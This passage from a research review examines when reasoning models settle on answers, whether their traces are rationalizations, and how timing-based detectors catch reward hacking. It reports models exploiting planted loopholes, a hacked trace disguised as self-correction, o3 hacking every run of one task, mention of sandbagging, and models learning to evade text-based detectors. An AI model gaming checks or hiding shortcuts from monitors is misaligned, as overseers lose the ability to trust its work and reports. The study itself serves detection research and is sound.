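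The paper emphasizes confabulation and non-entailment, but neither was the most common pattern. In a random sample of 200 classified traces, 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them, while 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to pick a falsehood that fits its new answer. That is plausible for the 47 confabulations, but in the 108 traces with both faults, the push may have damaged the model's reasoning.

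The push also continued while the model stated its answer, so it may have influenced that final choice directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final sentence. Their experiment shows that pushing along a direction found before the trace can change the answer, but not that the model's own early choice normally produces the answer this way, or that a model writes false premises when nobody is forcing a wrong answer on it.

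In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model the team tested, steering along the probe's direction had barely more effect than steering in a random direction. This was true even for the anachronism questions, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports more success with a different decision. Before reasoning models had written any visible reasoning, its probes could predict whether they would call an external tool, and steering with directions from these early activations influenced that decision. Deciding to look something up usually takes less work than answering the question, so a model could plausibly do it earlier.

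### Whether the trace could have changed the answer

Cox and colleagues also tampered with the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced it with three dots. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges cover the five models.

| Task | Answers that change without the reasoning | Answers that change with misleading reasoning |
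|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social questions | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning left most answers unchanged, even on the logic puzzles, where two of the Qwen models changed none of their 50 answers. This is hard to reconcile with the probes' AUROC of only about 0.70 for those two models. The models may have solved the puzzles while processing the last few words before the answer, or the simple probes may have missed information that was already there. A low AUROC is therefore only weak evidence that an answer forms during the reasoning.

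A model can have an answer available before it starts reasoning and still change it. The anachronism questions show this most clearly. Probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach them, but misleading reasoning still changed more than half of those answers.

Whether this means that the trace could have changed the answer depends on whether we include traces the model might not have written itself. Another model wrote the misleading edits. The original model might never have written anything that gave a reason to doubt its answer, and then its own trace could not have changed it. Resistance to misleading text is also not always a bad sign, since most users would want a model to keep a correct answer when someone gives it faulty reasoning.

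Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested whether reasoning changes a model's answers to questions about future events. Most of their test prompts included five news articles. They made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer with an empty reasoning section, then compared this answer with its most common answer in ten runs with reasoning. The two answers matched on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two other sets. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

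The mismatches probably overstate the effect of reasoning, because answers also vary between repeated runs with reasoning. A smaller model from the same family gave its most common answer in only 66% of runs, even at the least random setting tested. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the reasoning had little influence on many of these forecasts. When the forced answers were concentrated on one candidate, Sarfati and colleagues could let the model skip its reasoning, which used 30% to 47% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. But the reasoning may have had little to add, because a model can find an answer in an article as it reads the prompt, and reasoning can't supply a missing fact. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned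 the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't.

### Answers that form during the trace

The first premise fails in multi-step arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with examples of how to write out each step. They trained a separate probe for each combination of token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set.

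On problems like this one, the best probe on the prompt recovered the final answer only 17.8% to 26.0% of the time across nine models. Five models had exactly the same figure, 17.8%, so their probes had probably learned only to guess the most common digit. During the trace, accuracy rose to between 93.2% and 100%. The probes could recover a value from the prompt when there was nothing to calculate. If a problem stated that B = 2, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B recovered B before the trace every time.

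Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different problem. Replacing activations in the trace often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. The final answer depended mostly on the last few steps. However, the test favours the trace, because the researchers fixed the trace's text and let the model generate only the token they were studying. The test therefore can't detect any influence the problem statement has on the answer by shaping what the model writes.

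Han and colleagues found a similar pattern on their synthetic puzzles. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (18.0%). The probe was no more accurate halfway through the trace, or even 16 tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion. One token before the answer, its accuracy was 85.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's results fit this pattern, since it answered at chance without reasoning and solved 51.1% of the puzzles with it.

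*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar result on school mathematics problems. It stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their reasoning and found that the answer was not fixed early. But when a model read a completed trace, it tended to copy the answer stated there without retracing the steps. Reasoning can therefore be essential while a model is producing an answer but have little influence once the answer is written.

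These results are compatible with the probes' near-perfect performance on anachronisms. Kudo and colleagues, discussing an earlier write-up of Cox's experiments, point out that a model can answer questions about anachronisms from facts or common sense, whereas it has to work out the logic puzzles, like the sums in Kudo and colleagues' own experiments.

### An expert who knows at once

Suppose a visitor hands an experienced geologist a piece of granite. She recognizes it immediately, then explains that its crystals are large enough to see, so the rock must have cooled slowly underground. With a good enough brain scan, someone could have read her answer before she spoke. The answer was her own judgement, it caused what she said, and her explanation wasn't going to change it. These four facts don't make her explanation a rationalization, because she recognized the rock by the crystals she describes.

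A trainee gives the same answer with the same explanation, but he took the answer from a label on the box. The four premises are true of him too, and his explanation is a rationalization. The two cases differ in the grounds for the answer, which the premises don't mention. The inference therefore needs a fifth premise, that the choice rested on something other than the reasons in the trace.

We can tell the trainee and the geologist apart without knowing when either of them decided. Changing the label would change only the trainee's answer. If the label stayed the same but the rock were replaced with one that has no visible crystals, the geologist would change her answer and the trainee would not.

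Some cases fall in between. Another geologist might recognize granite by its general appearance and mention the crystals only because textbooks do. The explanation would be correct and could convince a colleague, but it would not describe how the geologist reached the answer. A model may do the same when it recalls the answer to a well-known problem and then writes out a derivation. The derivation is good enough for a reader who only wants to check the answer, but it is misleading for someone who wants to predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar problem.

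Cox and colleagues, like Lanham and colleagues, use "post-hoc reasoning" broadly enough to cover what the first geologist does. They note that such reasoning can be efficient, since a model that is already confident gains little by deriving its answer again. Their finding of early answers is evidence of post-hoc reasoning in this broad sense, but not of rationalization.

### What caused the answer and when it settled

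Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran an experiment much like changing the label on the box. They gave three models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to each option in turn. A hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag that named the correct choice. (Other studies use such hints to simulate cheating.) They sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

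- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the model keeps its original answer despite the hint.
- Aligned: the model gives the hinted option, as it had done without the hint.

Models rarely switched to an option that the hint didn't point to, so the hint, rather than random variation, probably caused most of the switches. Models resisted the hint most often on algebra problems and gave many more motivated answers on common-sense questions.

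Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer, and the trace may not mention the hint in either case. For hints given as expert opinions or tags, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded the traces that mentioned the hint. They then trained non-linear probes to tell the two kinds of response apart, using activations from either just before the trace or its end. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the whole trace and a description of the hint, and had it judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

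The probes did about as well before the trace as the monitor did after reading all of it. At the end of the trace, the probes did better than the monitor, by a clear margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROC for distinguishing motivated cases in advance from both aligned and resistant ones was between 0.65 and 0.82. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model, so a stronger one might close some of the gap.

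A probe could succeed before the trace even if the model hasn't yet settled on the hinted answer. The hint agrees with the answer the model would give anyway in aligned cases and conflicts with that answer in motivated cases. A probe could separate the two by detecting that conflict, or by detecting that the model is uncertain and therefore easily swayed. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use.

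Their labels record what caused an answer, not when the model settled on it. Suppose that the hint points to B and the model answers B:

| | Would have answered B anyway | Answers B because of the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on B before the trace | Knows the answer and explains it | Adopts the hint and then defends it |
| Settles on B during the trace | Works out the answer | Gets stuck and falls back on the hint, or checks B because of the hint and finds that it is right |

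A probe like Cox and colleagues' can help distinguish the rows, and one like Mirtaheri and Belkin's can help distinguish the columns. Only a model that adopts the hint and then defends it is clearly rationalizing. If the hint merely leads the model to check B first, the trace omits the hint's role, but the check is a real reason for the answer. To identify rationalization, researchers would need to establish both what caused the answer and when the model settled on it, for the same response.

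Another of Mirtaheri and Belkin's results shows how easily the two can be confused. They trained probes to recover the hinted option as Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint. At one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. The high accuracy at the start doesn't show an early decision, because the model has just read the hint. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But across their experiments, even at the end of the trace, the probes could often recover the hinted option when the model had rejected it.

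Sarfati and colleagues tested how individual news articles in a prompt affected the stated confidence of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. They removed one article at a time and recorded how much the confidence changed. In 460 cases it moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary runs. The articles may have influenced the model's confidence in ways that its reasoning didn't show. But each confidence figure was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been due to chance rather than the missing article.

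When they inserted a misleading article instead, the model adopted its claim and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. If the larger forecasting model behaves the same way, it may often settle on a bad forecast before it starts to reason and still write a trace that cites the article that misled it.

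## Whether early commitment exposes shortcuts and reward hacking

In the hint experiments, researchers planted a shortcut and knew where to look for its effects, but training can also teach a model shortcuts that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might delete a test that its program fails. The flaw can also be an odd bias in the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case at OpenAI in which a scoring network gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. As a result, several models kept mentioning them.

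Sometimes the trace describes the exploit. In other cases it looks like an ordinary solution, and a monitor that reads only the text has little evidence of the exploit. Timing might still reveal it, because shortcuts are usually easier than the task itself. A model that relies on one should be able to produce a passing answer long before its written reasoning supports that answer.

### Passing the check with part of the trace

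Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. They cut a finished trace at increasing percentages of its length, force an answer at each cut and run the check on it. For math problems, they sample five answers per cut and record the share that pass. For programming problems, they take one program per cut and record the share of test cases it passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these pass rates plotted against the percentage of the trace.

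Here are two invented traces that both end in a passing answer:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Model that needs its reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

TRACE measures how early the model can pass the check, which is only sometimes how early it commits to an answer. If the pass rate jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and stays there, the score is 1 minus the fraction of the trace before the jump, so a high score corresponds to an early commitment time. But when the check accepts many different answers, a model can score high without settling on one. If any negative number passes, for example, a model can answer −3 at one cut and −22 at the next and still get the highest possible score.

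### Planted loopholes in mathematics and code

To test the detector, Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with a known loophole, either in the prompt or in the check:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears before the question, like a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit cheating if it does | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

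The researchers trained a Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each until it earned more reward than a copy trained without the loophole. They counted a response as a hack if it passed only because of the loophole. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. For loopholes in the check, they rescored the response with a sound check.

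One hacked trace shows how reward hacking can look like self-correction to a monitor. The problem is to find how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The model counts 56 sets of three corners, later subtracts 36 from 16 to get −20, notes that this must be wrong, and concludes after "re-evaluation" that the answer is 24, the number planted in the prompt. But when forced to answer well before that point, the model already gave 24.

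TRACE flags a response that scores above the same model's average before training. F1 measures a detector's accuracy by combining the share of hacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector has an F1 of 1. On responses from hacking models and their honest copies, TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher on mathematics than that of a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the traces, and more than 30% higher on code than that of a 32-billion-parameter one. The length of the traces did not help detect hacking, because it changed in similar ways in both kinds of model.

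A detector could do well on that comparison by recognizing which model wrote a response. So the researchers also tested TRACE on responses from a single hacking model, Qwen2.5-3B, given prompts with and without the planted answer. On mathematics, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1.0, while the monitor's levelled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics training problems contained the planted answer, TRACE still rose above 0.8 once the model had learned to use that answer.

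Some of this success may come from detecting the planted answer itself, because most prompts in the honest group had none. But TRACE separated the groups even though the difference in difficulty should have made that harder. The hacked responses are to problems the model fails without help, while the honest ones are to problems it can solve. Models tend to settle early on easy problems, so the honest responses should have had fairly high scores too.

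### Where TRACE has trouble

TRACE did worse in a later paper that shares an author with the original, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026). They tested it at the stage of training when hacking has appeared but isn't yet the norm, when a warning would be most useful. TRACE's F1 was about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 on mathematics in the early steps. Their own method, which uses the changes that each trace would make to the model's weights if the model trained on it, reached about 0.8 on code and logic. Unlike TRACE, it needs someone to label a few examples.

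The multiple-choice result is unsurprising because a model can guess among five options without reasoning, so its answer may be available early whether or not the question has a loophole. The original TRACE paper also warns that its method is meant for tasks that require written reasoning.

The kind of shortcut matters too. One experiment in TRACE disguised the planted answer as a small calculation, writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn this shortcut, and when they used it, they had to do the calculation in their traces, where the monitor could detect it. Timing and text monitoring therefore seem to have different strengths. Timing should be best at catching shortcuts that give the answer directly, since these leave the least evidence in the text.

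The score depends on percentages of the trace, so it also rises without reward hacking if training makes a model check its answers for longer. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested the adjustment.

### Agreement with the model's own answer

TRACE needs a check that can score every forced answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, replaced the check with the model's own final answer. They gave the first 50 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B. Each problem appeared once as usual and once with the correct answer added as a hint, for a total of 100 traces. They cut each trace every 30 tokens and forced five answers at each cut:

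c(t) = share of the five forced answers after t tokens that match the final answer

latency = min { t / T : c(t) ≥ 0.8 }

where T is the length of the trace. This records the first time that at least four of the five answers match, even if agreement later falls, so it is looser than rules that require the answer to stay fixed.

| Measure | Median without hint | Median with hint | AUROC | AUROC when both answers are right |
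|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0.727 | 0.032 | 0.878 | 0.931 |
| Average share of forced answers that disagree | 0.657 | 0.000 | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Highest c(t) minus lowest c(t) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.926 | 0.967 |
| Share of the trace in which agreement falls | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.520 | 0.525 |

The model typically needed 73% of its trace to reach agreement without the hint, compared with 3% with it. It reached agreement later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs, and moving the threshold from 0.8 to other values between 0.5 and 1.0 hardly changed the results. The last row of the table covers the team's original idea, which was that honest reasoning would sometimes move away from the final answer and then return. This pattern almost never appeared in the curves.

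In the same data, timing was much less informative about errors than about the hint. Without the hint, the median latency was 0.727 for the 40 right answers and 0.749 for the 10 wrong ones. That is a gap of about 2 percentage points, whereas the hint changed the latency by about 70.

It is less clear that the method detects reward hacking. Nobody trained this model to exploit anything. The hint also stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced the answers, so a model that has just read "the answer is 18" can repeat 18 whether or not it would have relied on the hint in its reasoning.

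The accuracy figures make this concern more serious. The model solved 40 problems without the hint, and with it solved the same 40 plus six more. So the hint can have turned a wrong answer into a right one at most six times in these runs. The model reached the other 40 answers without help too, yet the measures separated those pairs best. Shen and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the measures don't just detect errors, but it also means that the method responds strongly to hints that made no difference to the final answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin, who use probes to detect hint-driven answers, would call most of these responses aligned rather than motivated.

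Shen and colleagues call early commitment a "calibrated suspiciousness signal rather than proof of hacking" and propose using it to rank traces for closer inspection. They also note two ways in which single traces can mislead. Easy problems can produce early agreement without a hint, and agreement usually came late when the model had a hint but still answered wrongly (median latency of 1, in only four cases).

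### Confidence without a reference answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, dropped the reference answer as well. Their detector, ConfLens, forces the start of an answer after each reasoning step and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on the next token:

confidence = Σ p(token) · log p(token), over the whole vocabulary

The result is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. As in TRACE, the final score is the area under the curve. ConfLens was about 11 to 18 times as fast as TRACE because the model doesn't have to write several complete answers at each step.

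The team tested three kinds of shortcut. In the explicit version, the prompt attributes the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In the implicit version, the model has learned during training that the number before the question is the answer. In the third, training used a biased check, which accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a "2" in code. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only with the help of the hint or the biased check. The tests used three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4o served as the text monitor. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

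| Task and shortcut | AUROC, TRACE | AUROC, ConfLens | F1, GPT-4o | F1, TRACE | F1, ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, biased check | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.601 | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
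| Code, biased check | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Both timing methods worked well when training had taught the model to exploit a mathematics loophole. They were weaker on the professor's hint, which the model had not been trained to exploit. In all three models, ConfLens did better than TRACE on that hint, but TRACE had the higher AUROC on the implicit hint in mathematics, so neither method is clearly better across the two hints. On code, ConfLens had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.77 across the three models, which is too low to judge a single response.

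Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results on code to its longer answers. These are a particular problem for ConfLens because it uses only one token. If the answer is a list, the first token may be just an opening bracket, and the model can be confident in the bracket long before it settles on the list's contents. ConfLens also doesn't track which answer the model favours, so a model that was certain of a different number after every step would still get a high score.

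One of the other confidence measures that failed tracked the probability of the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.947 for implicit hints in mathematics but only 0.100 for the biased check, where it ranked shortcuts and honest responses in the wrong order about 90% of the time. The shortcut for that check leads to a wrong answer that is a multiple of 5, so a model that commits to it early gives the correct answer a low probability throughout.

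Asking the model how likely its reasoning was to succeed was also an unreliable way to detect shortcuts. In most settings, the models reported lower confidence when they were taking a shortcut, with AUROCs as low as 0.135. Zhang and colleagues compare this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A simpler explanation is that the models answered the question as asked, since one of the prompts asked whether the partial reasoning was sound, and the reasoning that accompanies a shortcut often isn't.

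Measuring agreement among eight sampled answers worked better, with AUROCs of 0.702, 0.923 and 0.941 on mathematics. The paper lists the same three figures for TRACE, which counts how many answers pass instead of how many agree. The two measures should differ at least slightly, as they do on code, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### Why a matched comparison helps

Timing separates hinted from unhinted answers much better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. A likely reason is that these experiments compare like with like. When the same model answers the same question with and without a hint, a difference in timing can't come from the question's difficulty. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model settles at these points in its trace:

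| | Without a shortcut | With a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 10% | 2% |
| Hard question | 80% | 15% |

The shortcut makes the model settle earlier on both questions. But no single threshold separates shortcut answers from honest ones, because any threshold that catches the shortcut on the hard question (15%) also flags the honest answer to the easy one (10%). Someone who knew how long the model normally takes on each question could tell them apart.

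Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, use matched comparison to score a different kind of detector, which reads a coding model's activations and the files it produces. They calculate the AUROC separately for each programming problem, comparing only hacked and honest attempts at that problem, and then average the results, so a detector can't raise its score by learning which problems are easy to cheat on.

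Matched prompts are hard to find outside an experiment. If investigators know what the shortcut is, they can remove it and see whether the answer changes, which is more direct evidence than timing. Timing is most useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is, but then nobody can produce a matched prompt that lacks it.

TRACE offers a partial solution during training, because the model from before training can serve as the comparison. In the main experiments, the average TRACE score stayed flat in models trained without a loophole and rose in those that learned to exploit one. The researchers then sorted responses in the mixed training data into two groups by score and asked a language model to describe the differences, and it found the planted problem numbers. This use is promising because a group of high-scoring responses can reveal a flaw even if some of them don't exploit it. But the comparison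 fails if the earlier model already exploits the loophole, and a model that has improved at a task without exploiting a loophole may also settle earlier.

Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalized early answers during training, the model would learn to hide its shortcut until the end of the trace, though they did not test this. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a detector based on the words in the code as a penalty. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to write shortcuts without the telltale wording. A penalty based on activations kept working over the training runs they tried, but nobody has shown that a penalty based on timing would.

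### False alarms when hacking is rare

Most of these experiments contain many hacked responses. A deployed detector may have to find a few among thousands of honest ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 responses are hacks, and that a detector catches 90% of hacks but also flags 10% of honest responses:

- Of the 100 hacked responses, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 honest responses, it flags 990.
- Of its 1,080 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%.

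In general, if b is the share of hacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The same detector gives very different results as hacks become rarer:

| Share of responses that are hacks | Share of alarms that are real | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

These invented error rates are close to those in the experiments. Shen and colleagues correctly classified 89 of 100 traces by latency, using the threshold that worked best on those same traces. If 1% of responses are hacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real.

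F1 depends on how common positive cases are, as well as on the detector. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid F1 because misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in real use. They report the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. Even this limit would allow nearly 990 false alarms in the example.

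A shortcut rate of 1% is realistic in some settings. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when the prompt did not encourage them. On prompts that did encourage shortcuts, their best detector caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other attempts. If it performed as well on ordinary prompts, about half of its alarms would still be false.

Hacking is far more common in other settings. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked every run of one research task. The rate was more than 43 times higher in one set of tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring function, than in another. On tasks like those, even a mediocre detector's alarms would mostly be correct, so anyone who deploys a detector needs an estimate of how often hacking occurs on their own tasks.

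Even when only 1% of responses are hacks, the detector can save work. Reviewers would find 90 of the 100 hacks by examining its 1,080 alarms, whereas they would have to examine about 9,000 randomly chosen responses to find as many. But they would need evidence other than timing to tell the real alarms from the false ones. Many false alarms would come from easy questions that the model had answered honestly and immediately, and measuring the timing again would only flag the same responses.

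## How difficulty and confidence can hide or create a link

Whether early answers look reliable can depend on which questions a researcher asks. Suppose some of the questions are misleading because they resemble familiar questions but have a different answer. The model settles on the familiar answer at once and is usually wrong.

| Kind of question | Number | Model settles | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
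| Easy | 400 | Early | 380 (95%) |
| Misleading | 200 | Early | 40 (20%) |
| Hard | 400 | Late | 280 (70%) |

The model settles early on 600 questions and gets 420 of them right, which is 70%. It is also right on 70% of the questions where it settles late. Commitment time therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although the model's hasty answers to misleading questions are wrong four times in five. Leaving out one kind of question changes the result completely:

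| Questions in the test | Early answers right | Late answers right | AUROC of late settling as a sign of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| No misleading questions | 95% | 70% | 0.72 |
| No easy questions | 20% | 70% | 0.28 |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Early answers are more accurate than late ones whenever less than a third of the early answers are to misleading questions, so on a benchmark with few such questions, early commitment will look like a sign that an answer is correct.

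Pooling easy and hard problems would also blur a link between wording and correctness in real traces that is clear on the easy problems. *ReasonOps* (2026) compares how often models write steps that commit to a line of reasoning, such as drawing an inference, with how often they write reflective ones, such as proposing a hypothesis. On easy problems, committal steps led by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and by 7.5 in incorrect ones, and this lead separated correct from incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, the lead was slightly larger in incorrect traces (34.9 points, compared with 30.4 in correct ones), but that difference could be due to chance.

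### Three ways to measure difficulty

Researchers can try to correct for this by taking difficulty into account, but the result depends on how they measure difficulty. In the invented example, people might rate the misleading questions as hard because those questions mislead them too. Among the questions rated hard, early answers would then be right 20% of the time and late ones 70%, so timing would now help predict whether an answer is right.

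A researcher could instead use the model's own failure rate on each question, but that already separates all three kinds, so timing would add nothing. A researcher could also check how often repeated runs agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed and were wrong. If runs agree as often on misleading questions as on easy ones, this measure puts both in the same group.

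| Measure of difficulty | AUROC for errors, difficulty alone | With timing added |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| The model's own failure rate | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So timing can be useless by itself and still improve a prediction that includes difficulty. It can also add nothing to that prediction, either because the measure of difficulty already contains the same information or because both fail on the same questions.

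### Confidence, commitment and truth

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects the chance that its answer is right or the model's willingness to stand by it. In this study, "commitment" means showing an answer to a user instead of abstaining, so the study doesn't measure when an answer settles.

The models answered a question and then rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate request, they saw their answer again and chose whether to show it or say "I don't know". For two Gemma models, Kumaran trained separate probes on the activations just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining. One predicted the later decision and the other predicted whether the answer was correct.

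| Model | Probe's target | AUROC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (main model) | Decision to show the answer | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B (main model) | Correctness | 0.66 | about 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Decision to show the answer | 0.95 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Correctness | 0.64 | 0.034 |

The last column gives partial η², a measure of how much of the variation in a probe's output goes with its target:

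partial η² = variation due to the target / (variation due to the target + unexplained variation)

In Gemma 4, the decision accounts for about half of the variation in the decision probe's output, while correctness accounts for about 6% of the variation in the correctness probe's output. These figures largely measure how well each probe works, which the AUROCs already measure, so they aren't separate evidence.

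It is unsurprising that the decision is easier to predict. The model makes that decision itself, from information it already has, whereas correctness depends on facts it may lack. The more striking result is how little the decision had to do with the truth. On these short factual questions, Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. The answers it chose to show were right about 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all its answers. Even a perfect probe for the decision would therefore be almost useless for detecting errors:

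AUROC = (1 + 0.169 − 0.141) / 2 = 0.514

For Gemma 3, which withheld 62.2% of its right answers and 75.1% of its wrong ones, the figure would be 0.56.

Reported confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average across eight models. That gap alone doesn't show that confidence reflects anything besides the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct. If a model gives every answer above some level of confidence and withholds the rest, its confidence will predict the decision perfectly, even if some wrong answers have higher confidence than some right ones.

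To test this, Kumaran removed the part of reported confidence that could be predicted from the probability the model gave to its chosen option. In four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The option's probability also predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than the ten-step scale did (0.53 to 0.65).

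A probe can therefore predict very well what a model will do with its answer without indicating much about whether the answer is true. The same applies to measures of commitment time. Researchers validate these measures by checking that the early reading matches the model's final answer, and a measure could pass that check every time even if all the final answers were wrong.

Kumaran's results also affect which kind of confidence to compare timing with. For a model that answers directly, the option's probability is the natural choice. It is less dependable for reasoning models, where reported confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. It also matters when the probability is measured. On hard graduate-level questions, the option's probability in Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of about 0.52 when Kumaran read it 95% of the way through the trace, and 0.58 after the trace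 had ended. Comparing timing with only the weaker reading could overstate how useful timing is.

### Several runs of the same question

Difficulty ratings are rough, and two questions with the same rating can differ in many ways. Comparing several runs of one question removes those differences. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 traces per question from four models and trained ordinary probes to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer. They then calculated the AUROC across different questions and within the same question:

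| Problem set | Across questions | Within the same question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the four models. Most of the probes' apparent skill disappeared when they had to compare runs of the same question, so they had probably learned to recognize questions that the models tend to get right. The exception was a distilled version of R1 on GSM8K, where the AUROC barely changed (0.63 and 0.62). He and colleagues got better results within questions by training directly on pairs of right and wrong traces, matched by question and by how far the reasoning had progressed. The activations therefore contain some information about how well a particular run is going, but ordinary probes mostly miss it.

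Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used the same idea to study the text of traces from ten reasoning models. They sampled 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average from each measurement:

adjusted value = value for this trace − average for all traces on this question

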